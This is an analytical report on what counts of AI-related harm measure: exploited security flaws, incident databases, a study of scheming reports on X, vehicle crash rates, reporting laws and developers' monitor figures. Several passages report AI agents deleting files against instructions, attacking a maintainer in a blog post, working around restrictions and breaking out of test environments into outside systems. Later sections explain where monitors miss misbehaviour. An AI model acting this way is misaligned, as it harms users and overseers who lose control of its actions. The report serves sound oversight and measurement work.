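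However, The Star reports that by late July there had been no rise in exploited flaws on the US government's list. That list is much shorter than Flashpoint's or VulnCheck's. For the first half of 2026, it had 82 exploited flaws by Flashpoint's count, while Flashpoint's list had 239 and VulnCheck's had 495. VulnCheck's decoy computers recorded attacks on 61 of its 495 flaws, but only 12 of those 61 were on the government's list.

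Lists of exploited flaws also depend on detection. Someone has to notice an attack, identify the flaw and report it, so part of any rise may come from better monitoring. The number of exploited flaws still depends less on tools that search code for flaws than the number of CVEs does, because those tools don't detect attacks.

The fairest comparison in Garrity's report is between flaws of the same age. Attackers exploited about 200 of the CVEs from the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 and 196 for similar periods in 2025 and 2024. Early exploitation therefore barely rose, despite thousands of extra CVEs. But attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so the extra CVEs may still lead to more exploitation later.

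A level count of exploited flaws doesn't prove that the extra flaws were harmless, either. There are only so many attackers, and they need only a few good ways in. If software gained 10,000 new flaws, attackers might still use only 200 but have more to choose from. The lists also count each exploited flaw once, whether attackers used it against one company or 10,000. Figures for break-ins and losses would measure harm better, although victims often keep break-ins secret.

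Attackers also seem to be getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Some of this drop could occur even if attackers work no faster, because when there are many more recent flaws, a larger share of the flaws they exploit will be recent.

Garrity also examined 1,061 flaws that people found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for CVEs in general. If AI were finding mostly trivial flaws, one would expect a lower share. The flaws are recent, though, so the share may grow, and with only 14 cases the underlying rate could be between about 0.7% and 2.2%.

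By November, attackers had exploited 2 of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, compared with about six expected at the usual rate. VulnCheck treats the low number as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number would also be low if the warnings had led people to fix the flaws in time. Knowing how severe the flaws were and when each was fixed would help decide between these explanations.

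### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A vulnerability report protects users only after someone has written a fix and users have installed it. Anthropic publishes figures for the earlier of these steps. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to Mythos so that they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source code itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, the people who look after each project. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals on its public dashboard:

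| Open-source flaws, to 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic also keeps a ledger of individual findings, which VulnCheck analyzed. After removing duplicates and withdrawn findings, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

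The dashboard counts 629 fixes and the ledger 217 because they use different criteria. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the dashboard includes every flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic. The ledger's total covers only entries with the status "fixed". Maintainers have fixed about 12% of the reported flaws by the dashboard's count and about 4% by the ledger's.

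The trend also depends on the choice of source. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives September totals of 421 on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. In the next two months, the dashboard's total grew by 208 and the ledger's by 15. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, used the smaller figure to argue that fixing had stalled, although the dashboard suggests that it continued.

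Even by the dashboard's count, the number of unfixed flaws has grown. According to a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026), Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws by May and knew of 97 fixes, which left 1,499 unfixed. By November, the share that maintainers had fixed had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unfixed had nearly tripled to 4,458.

These figures cover only the flaws that Anthropic itself reported in open-source software. Companies in the project can fix their own products without telling anyone, and Chrome's 433 fixes show how fast a well-staffed team can work. But according to Dudley and Burke, Mythos found flaws faster than even Microsoft could fix them.

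AI may also speed up fixes. At the CVE Program's forum, a speaker from the bank Capital One described using AI to write fixes and said about 80% of them needed no changes from human reviewers. Most other participants who described their experience said reports were increasing faster than their teams could handle. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, reported little relief from automation.

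An honest researcher who finds a flaw does not make it more dangerous, but attackers can use similar tools to find it before it is fixed. In Anthropic's ledger, duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while the reports wait. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that from 2027 Anthropic will shorten its deadline for serious flaws because AI makes rediscovery more likely. A shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers to act, but if they miss it, attackers may learn about a flaw that still has no fix.

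### Leaks and fixes that help attackers

Publishing a flaw can lead to attacks even when a fix is ready. In early 2026 an AI research agent found a serious vulnerability in software from the company BeyondTrust. Greig reports that one group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. Customers who installed the fix immediately were safer than before, but those who waited a week may have been worse off than if nobody had found the flaw, at least until attackers discovered it themselves.

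News of a flaw can also leak before the fix is released. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), news of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their websites. Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but no known mass attacks.

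The two flaws would add only two entries to the CVE catalogue. The disruption came from how many websites used PHP and how the news spread, which is another reason the number of flaws is a poor guide to harm.

### False reports and curl's bounty

False reports use up the time maintainers need for real flaws. The developers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data over the internet, started a bounty in 2019. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project. But the share of reports that were real fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025, partly because people were submitting plausible nonsense written by AI. The volunteers went from reading fewer than 7 reports for each real flaw to reading more than 20. Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026.

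Bug bounties pay only for real flaws, but people lose almost nothing by submitting a false report. When AI made reports easy to write, the bounties began to attract so many false ones that reviewing submissions took more work than the useful finds justified.

The quality of AI-written reports has since improved, but Anthropic's reports to curl were mixed. According to Poireault, Stenberg received 45 reports from the company and had published 34 by early November. Of those 34, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had yet to decide on 9. Real vulnerabilities thus made up 24% of the 25 settled reports.

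Anthropic's published figure for valid findings is 94.2%, but it measures something different from the curl figure. It covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. At maintainers' request, many reports now go to them without review. Curl has been examined unusually closely and may have few serious flaws left to find, so a low rate there doesn't show that the rate is low everywhere. A random sample of reports from many projects, judged by people who work neither for Anthropic nor for a competitor, would give a more useful figure.

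In October, curl's developers stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws. People now have to post them publicly, where more volunteers can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of earlier reports were below high severity, so this should save a lot of time. However, attackers can now read about these flaws before anyone has fixed them.

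## Public counts of AI incidents

Public counts of AI incidents come mainly from news reports because companies that build or use AI have had little obligation to disclose their systems' failures. Software companies, by contrast, contribute to the CVE catalogue by publishing flaws in their own products.

### How the two main databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID), launched in 2020, collects alleged cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a case, usually by sending in a news article, and human editors decide whether it belongs. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the 5,866 submissions. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a small group of people reads.

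The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the largely automatic AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Language models sort groups of news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant stories.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, includes figures from both AIID and the OECD monitor. AIID's count was below 100 incidents a year until 2022, and it rose 55% from 233 for 2024 to 362 for 2025. The OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026 and averaged 326 over six months, about 11 times AIID's monthly average for 2025.

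Some of this gap comes from duplicates. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a later article about a lawsuit or trial can count as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 about US chatbots and self-harm. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. Some entries are also likely to be false alarms. The automated explanation for one entry on the OECD site describes a claim about job losses as anonymous and unverified, but still classes it as an incident.

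AIID has fewer duplicates, but its growth depends on what its editors look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists the entries added over three months, and the February, May and August 2026 editions continue the series.

| Three months to the end of | Entries added to AIID |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 101 |
| January 2026 | 108 |
| April 2026 | 109 |
| July 2026 | 148 |

The last figure is 36% higher than the one before. But Atherton warns that clusters among the 148 new entries partly reflect what the editors researched and don't measure how often harm occurred. After seeing reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the country's local news for earlier cases. At least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Other new entries describe incidents that are years old, including a wrongful arrest from 2021.

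Yearly totals also change after publication. TechRound reported 346 incidents for 2025, and Stanford HAI later reported 362. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that AIID keeps updating its figures for past years. A fair comparison would use each year's total as it stood the same number of months after the year ended, because the older year has otherwise had longer to accumulate entries.

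### More harm, more attention or more use

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) presents AIID's figures as evidence that documented harm is accelerating. It also calls the counts "severe underestimates", because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about incidents and the legal thresholds for reporting are high.

The counts are almost certainly too low, but this doesn't show that harm is growing, because the share of incidents that AIID captures may have risen. If AIID captured a share d of incidents in 2024, better detection alone could multiply its count by at most 1/d. A 55% rise in the count would therefore prove that incidents had increased only if AIID had captured more than 64% of them in 2024, and hardly anyone believes it captured that many.

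Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI's role, make a record and disclose it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the remaining cases get through each step, 1.6% reach the database. If 60% get through each step, 4.7% reach it, and the count triples although no more harm has occurred. Growing public interest in AI could plausibly raise the share that gets through several of the steps at once.

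The databases may add to this interest. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AIID blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian article described the post as a study. Articles like that may prompt more victims to come forward and more journalists to look for cases.

The counts may also be growing because people are using AI more. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributes the growth to the broader presence of AI systems, which now run at a scale where small errors surface quickly. If so, actual harm may have risen without the systems becoming more dangerous.

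The kinds of incident have also changed. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The share of deliberate incidents has risen every year since 2021, while the share due to a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen. Much of the growth therefore seems to come from people using AI for fraud and deception, so the total is a poor measure of how often AI systems make mistakes.

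### Separating use from harm per use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for separating these explanations. An analyst starts with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the risk, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, if possible from a direct source such as official crash records. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no verdict.

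Otherwise the verdict depends on whether exposure and harm per use are rising or falling:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Their main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a response that encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them.

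The incident databases were nearly useless for this question. AIID had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harms in those entries rose far more, from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries. One was based on an assessment of chatbot characters that promoted various harms. The other was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and OpenAI's decision to publish that figure raised the recorded harm several thousandfold.

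Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their own estimate in three steps:

1. They estimated how many people in the US used any chatbot each week, from ChatGPT's worldwide users, its share of web traffic to chatbots and the share of its users in the US. The result rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to every chatbot and to both years.
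3. OpenAI had also tested how its models responded to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From these results, they assumed that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these shares to every chatbot too.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
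| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harmful conversations increased, but relevant conversations increased faster, so the verdict is "mitigating".

To show how uncertain this is, Mengesha and colleagues repeatedly drew the four totals at random from ranges around their estimates. The ranges extended by a factor of two in each direction for harm and 1.5 for exposure. The verdict was "mitigating" in 58.6% of the draws and "escalating" in 9.8%. In the other 31.6%, the trends were too unclear to classify.

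The width of each range was a rough guess, so these weights are not measured probabilities. The method also draws harm and exposure independently, although here the researchers calculated one from the other. If their estimate of the number of chatbot users or the 0.15% figure were too high, both totals would be too high, but the share of conversations with a harmful response would not change. The conclusion about harm per use therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models.

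Those tests may not apply to other chatbots, but ChatGPT accounted for most chatbot use. Its share was falling towards 60% by the end of 2025. Even if it had been that low all year and no other chatbot had improved, the overall share of harmful responses would still have fallen from 60% to about 44%.

The absolute numbers are much less reliable. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests, and its models probably did better in ordinary ones, so 4 million is likely too high. The estimate also doesn't measure how many people were harmed, because some who received a bad response would not have been.

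Yearly totals also don't show changes within a year. Harm had probably already fallen steeply by the end of 2025, although the yearly totals alone suggest it was still growing. On the researchers' assumptions, about 31,000 conversations a week had a harmful response in January 2024 (34 million users × 0.15% × 60%). In December 2025 it was about 29,000 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%), although seven times as many people were using chatbots. The 2025 total was higher because the number of users grew for months before the models improved.

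Outside experts could test the verdict by using one fixed standard to grade a random sample of each company's real conversations from before and after the changes. They would need the companies' cooperation and strong protection for users' privacy.

Some questions can't be answered with public data. Mengesha and colleagues also looked at AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms. One annual report listed 117 data breaches at such firms in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches recorded in the financial sector as a whole rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers think the fall at large firms mainly reflects chance and changes in who contributed data. They gave no verdict because no source identifies which of the attacks involved AI.

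### Posts about scheming

In AI research, scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Such behaviour rarely makes the news. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London therefore looked for it in posts on the social network X.

Researchers collected 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI along with suspicious behaviour or a reaction such as shock. Each post had to include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. A cheap AI model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. The 895 posts that scored at least 5 described 698 separate incidents.

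Most of these were not scheming in the full sense. The researchers also included behaviour that was only covert or only contrary to what the user wanted, such as deleting files after being told not to. No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an AI agent had offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

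| | First month | Last month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 |

The lower two rows show whether people were simply posting more. If incidents had grown only as fast as the posts that passed the first filter, there would have been about 111 in the last month instead of 319. General complaints about AI grew even more slowly. Increased interest in misbehaving AI, or increased hostility to AI, is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise.

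The study also used the same scoring model throughout, as in a fixed-detector comparison, and the model agreed with human experts slightly better than they agreed with each other. But the model scored only posts, not everything that AI systems did. The share of incidents that people posted about could have changed, and that would have changed the count, just as more lactate tests raised the number of sepsis cases under an unchanged definition.

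Growth in the use of AI agents is the most obvious explanation that the comparisons don't rule out. An agent can delete files, send emails or change settings, so its misbehaviour is easier to notice than a chatbot's. OpenClaw, a popular free system for running agents, came out in November 2025, and several companies released more capable coding agents during the study. If people gave agents five times as much work, the number of incidents could rise fivefold even if agents misbehaved no more often per task. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their data can't distinguish the effect of growing use from that of a growing tendency to scheme.

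The quality of the evidence may have changed too. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum to be counted. If users learned to post clearer screenshots, many incidents that would once have scored 4 would now pass. The ratio of incidents to filtered posts nearly tripled, which could mean that more of the complaints were about real misbehaviour or that people were documenting it better.

Under the 1/d limit, better detection alone could explain a 4.9-fold rise unless the study had captured more than about 20% of all cases in its first month. It almost certainly captured far fewer, because it covered only one social network, many developers can't share their employers' work, and most people who see an agent do something odd probably don't post a screenshot. Any false alarms weaken this test further.

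Later figures from AIID don't show a clear trend. In May 2026 Atherton noted an increase in cases of agents causing damage, such as deleting a company's database. AIID added 12 entries about agents and cybersecurity in the three months to April and 11 in the three months to July. However, these counts use the date of the entry rather than the incident, and several notable agent cases from late July missed the cutoff. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found that AIID contained only a small fraction of their incidents. A better follow-up would repeat their search with the same terms and scoring model and divide the result by the number of tasks people gave to agents. Only the companies that run the models have good figures for the number of tasks, and some also count misbehaviour with their own monitors.

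The harm from these incidents was mostly minor or reversible. Some agents destroyed years of work, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that the worst cases may have been plain mistakes, with no hidden goal. That distinction affects what the count measures, though it may matter little to someone who has lost their data.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Incident records are much better for automated vehicles than for chatbots or agents. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which involved property damage rather than injury.

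The crash count nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the miles driven more than tripled, from about 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell by about 40%, from 9.4 to 5.4.

The distance driven in 2025 is uncertain. The researchers estimated it from figures published by Waymo, the largest US operator, and an estimate of Waymo's share of all automated driving. For that share, they averaged Waymo's 49% of the industry's total miles up to May and its 68% of crash reports. Using 49% alone would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using 68% alone would give about 7.5. The rate falls either way, so the conclusion is fairly robust, though the companies themselves supplied the mileage.

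The AI Incident Database (AIID) would be a poor substitute for official records of automated-vehicle collisions in California. Abraham and colleagues compared AIID's incidents involving automated vehicles with the collisions that companies must report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. From 2019 to early 2025, AIID had at most 4 incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant. If AIID tracks other kinds of harm equally badly, its monthly changes are very weak evidence of changes in how often those harms occur.

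AIID's count of these incidents stayed roughly level between late 2020 and late 2024, while the number per mile drifted down. The decline wasn't statistically significant, but it illustrates how a flat count can be consistent with improving safety if exposure grows.

The data that cars transmit affects which companies report the most crashes. A robotaxi's cameras and other sensors can alert its operator to a minor scrape within seconds. The maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may hear about a crash only if the car transmits data or someone complains. If two makers' cars are equally safe but only one maker's cars transmit crash data, that maker will report more crashes. Ranking the two by their reports would penalise the one with better information, much as Medicare's scores can penalise hospitals that scan more patients.

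Comparisons with human drivers have the same problem. People often settle small collisions without calling the police, so police records omit many of them. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the recorded human crash rate by the estimated share of crashes that police hear about.

The result can depend entirely on the estimate of how many human crashes go unreported. Suppose police record 2 crashes per million miles for human drivers and an automated fleet reports 4, so the fleet looks twice as dangerous. If police hear about only 40% of human crashes, the actual human rate is 5 and the fleet is safer. If they hear about 60%, the human rate is 3.3 and the fleet is more dangerous. Comparing only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag, requires less correction, but these crashes are rarer, so the comparison needs many more miles.

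### New legal duties to report

Several new laws require AI companies to report incidents to the authorities. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) summarises what each law covers.

| Law | What companies must report |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
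| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this clearly raises catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same incidents as in California |

In the EU, the reporting deadline is 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

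The resulting counts will not be comparable with AIID's. The California and New York laws apply only to a few developers of the most advanced models and would not cover most of the scams and fake videos in AIID. The EU's reporting duty covers more companies but generally applies only after harm has occurred, while AIID also includes near misses. Mengesha and colleagues add that none of these laws requires the reports to be made public, so outsiders may not see a full count.

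Where figures are published, they will probably rise at first whatever happens to safety. Suppose 40 reportable incidents occur every year, and the authorities hear of 2 a year before the law takes effect. If companies report 20 in the first year and 30 in the second, as their staff learn the rules, the count will have grown fifteenfold with no change in the number of incidents. English hospitals saw a much larger rise of this kind in the decade after the national reporting system began. For a type of incident that nobody reported before, the detection rate starts at zero, so the 1/d limit does not cap how much of the rise better reporting could explain.

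The number of incidents reported under California's rule on deception depends especially heavily on detection. A death is hard to miss, but a company will know that a model has deceived it only if it monitors the model closely enough to catch it. A developer with thorough monitoring could therefore have several cases to report when a careless competitor has none. Automated monitoring also misses some ordinary failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

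Regulators could make the counts easier to interpret by also asking companies, on the reporting form, how they discovered the incident and how much of the system's activity they were monitoring at the time. If newly installed monitors detected most of the additional incidents, better detection would be a likely explanation for the rise. A rise in incidents discovered because someone was injured or a service failed would be harder to explain that way.

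## Counts from AI developers' monitors and audits

Companies that develop AI know how many tasks their systems perform and keep detailed records of what the systems did, while outsiders usually have neither the counts nor the records. Developers use monitors, which are often AI models themselves, to read these records and flag suspected misbehaviour. They also run audits, in which they put a model through invented situations and score how it behaves. They publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports they issue with new models.

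Developers know how much activity their figures cover, so these figures should be easier to interpret than public incident counts. But developers keep changing their monitors and audits, so the figures in two reports often come from different monitors or audits.

### From an agent's activity to a published figure

When an AI agent works on a task, it reasons in text, runs commands and reads the results. Software logs these steps, and a monitor reads the log, flags anything suspicious and grades how serious it looks. People review the more serious flags, and the company decides which figures to publish. Changing how any of these stages is done can change the count even if the agents behave as before.

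Broader logging gives the monitor more activity to flag. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents. That change alone should raise the number of flags. A fair comparison would cover only the kinds of use that Anthropic monitored both before and after the change.

Monitoring for more kinds of misbehaviour can also raise the count. The monitor described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers 11 categories, up from 6, so its total could exceed an earlier one even if the newer model behaved better.

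Severity grading can greatly affect the count of serious flags, because minor flags far outnumber them. OpenAI uses a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader plan to misbehave. In a test on 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged Astra about 7,400 times at level 1 or 2, and 34 times at level 3. If a slightly stricter monitor had moved 1% of the minor flags up to level 3, the number of serious flags would have roughly tripled, to about 108.

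Human review can reduce the count, sometimes to zero. According to OpenAI, its monitor has assigned level 4 only by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor. A company with these results would report some level 4 cases if it published every flag, but none if it published only confirmed cases from real work.

The choice of unit can make a rate look larger or smaller. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that certain attempts to get around restrictions occurred in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response by the model, and an agent may produce hundreds during one task. If each task took 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% could mean up to 2% of tasks included such an attempt. OpenAI's 34 serious flags amount to 0.063% of tasks, counting only the agent's last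 turn in each, so the two companies' percentages aren't comparable. A ninefold rise in Anthropic's rate, from 0.001% to 0.009%, would also still be reported as "less than 0.01%".

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures on the coding agents its staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that a monitor built with the model GPT-5.4 Thinking had read tens of millions of task records over five months. The monitor reads each record, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of the task ending. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, and no real conversation reached the highest level.

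Many of the 1,000 alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke misbehaviour. A company that doubled this testing could therefore report more alerts from the same agents. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the total without knowing how many alerts came from ordinary work and how many of those were confirmed by reviewers.

The monitor had also flagged every case that employees reported separately. This tests the monitor's detection, because the employees' reports provide a second list of misbehaviour to compare with its own. The strength of the test depends on the number of reports, which IT Brief UK doesn't give. If employees reported 50 cases and the monitor flagged them all, its detection rate for cases of that kind is probably at least 94%. If they reported only 5, the rate could be as low as 55%.

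Even a long list of staff reports would reveal little about subtle misbehaviour. An employee is likely to notice that an agent has deleted the wrong files, but may not notice a small flaw it introduced into a program. The cases that staff report are probably also the easiest for the monitor to catch. Since everything on the staff's list was also on the monitor's, a capture-recapture estimate would be that the monitor had missed nothing, but this would leave out any cases that neither staff nor the monitor could have detected.

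OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure the share of misbehaviour that the monitor misses in ordinary use. The monitor performed perfectly in a separate test where agents tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI noted that this test was easier than real work in several respects.

The absence of alerts at the highest level is reassuring only if the monitor would have caught a good share of such cases. If it caught 10% of them and 20 occurred, there would be about a one in eight chance that it flagged none. The monitor also did not cover a small share of activity, less than 0.1%, mostly in custom or local setups. Out of 30 million records, that could be as many as 30,000, or 30 times the number of alerts.

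The alerts led to at least one improvement. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged an agent to work around a restriction, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. If the monitor didn't change, that decrease is better evidence about the agents' behaviour than the total of 1,000.

### From 20 flags to 60

Suppose a company's monitor flags 20 out of 10,000 tasks in the spring. By autumn the company has a new agent and a new monitor, which flags 60 out of 10,000. The simplest way to find out why is to run the new monitor on the spring records:

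| New monitor's flags on the spring tasks | Rise due to the monitor | Rise left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Threefold | None |
| 30 | 1.5-fold | Twofold |
| 20 | None | Threefold |

Any remaining rise could mean that the new agent behaves worse or that people have given it riskier tasks. The comparison also requires the spring records to be as complete as the autumn ones, because the new monitor will find less in records that contain the agent's commands but not its reasoning.

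The old monitor flagged 20 of the 10,000 spring tasks. Suppose the new monitor flags 60 of the same tasks. The new monitor then accounts for the whole rise, but the company still has to check whether the extra flags are correct. If it reviews every flag and confirms 16 of the old monitor's 20 and 48 of the new monitor's 60, the new monitor finds three times as many real cases, and 20% of its flags are false alarms, the same share as before.

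The company can estimate how many cases each monitor misses by adding 100 records of known misbehaviour to the spring records. The old monitor catches 20 of the added records and the new one catches 60. The old monitor caught 16 real cases, which gives an estimated total of 16 / 0.2 = 80. The new one caught 48, which gives the same total, 48 / 0.6 = 80. By this estimate, the old monitor missed 64 real cases and the new one misses 32, so undetected cases have halved while the count has tripled.

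Agreement between the two estimates is reassuring, because they would probably differ if the planted cases were unrealistic in a way that helped one monitor more than the other. But if both monitors caught real cases less often than planted ones, by the same proportion, the estimates would still agree and both would be too low. The estimates are also subject to chance. With only 100 planted cases, the new monitor's detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 69%, and the number of real cases from about 70 to 96.

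Planted cases cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone has thought of. Reviewers can look for other kinds by reading a random sample of the tasks that the monitor did not flag. In the example, 32 of these 9,940 tasks contain misbehaviour, or about 1 in 310. A sample of 500 would include one or two of them on average, and none about a fifth of the time. If reviewers found none, the company could be fairly confident that the monitor had missed no more than about 60 cases. A sample of this size could therefore reveal that the monitor was missing many cases, but it couldn't measure a small number of misses accurately.

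Reviewers can do better by concentrating on risky tasks. Suppose 940 of the unflagged tasks gave the agent access to passwords or let it delete data, and these included 24 of the 32 missed cases. Reading a random half of the 940 would turn up about 12 cases, enough for a rough estimate. Reading a smaller sample of the other 9,000 tasks would help reveal whether many missed cases were there instead.

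When misbehaviour is very rare, a random sample large enough to find it is impractical for people to read. If the monitor missed one case in every 30,000 tasks, reviewers would have to read about 90,000 unflagged records to have a 95% chance of finding even one. A slower and more expensive AI monitor could read that many, and people could check what it flagged, but it would be less useful if it tended to miss the same cases as the first monitor.

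### Searching old records again

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its old records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the first results of that search, three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of an outside organisation.

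Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the number then rose to four. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. In August, staff realised that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An automatic scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

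A chart of these incidents by date of discovery would show a sudden cluster in the summer, although at least one happened months earlier. The first search missed the fourth incident because its 141,000 transcripts didn't include the right ones, so a better monitor reading the same set would have missed it too.

The wider search is fairly good evidence that such break-ins were rare. It covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts and found no new incidents of similar severity. All four known incidents occurred in tests by a single outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, which also helps explain why they clustered there. But Anthropic already knew of the four when it designed the search, so finding them again is a weak test of the search. Even if it had not known, finding four out of four would be compatible with a detection rate of only 47%. The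 first stage also set aside 98% of the transcripts, and reading a random sample of those would show whether it had missed anything important.

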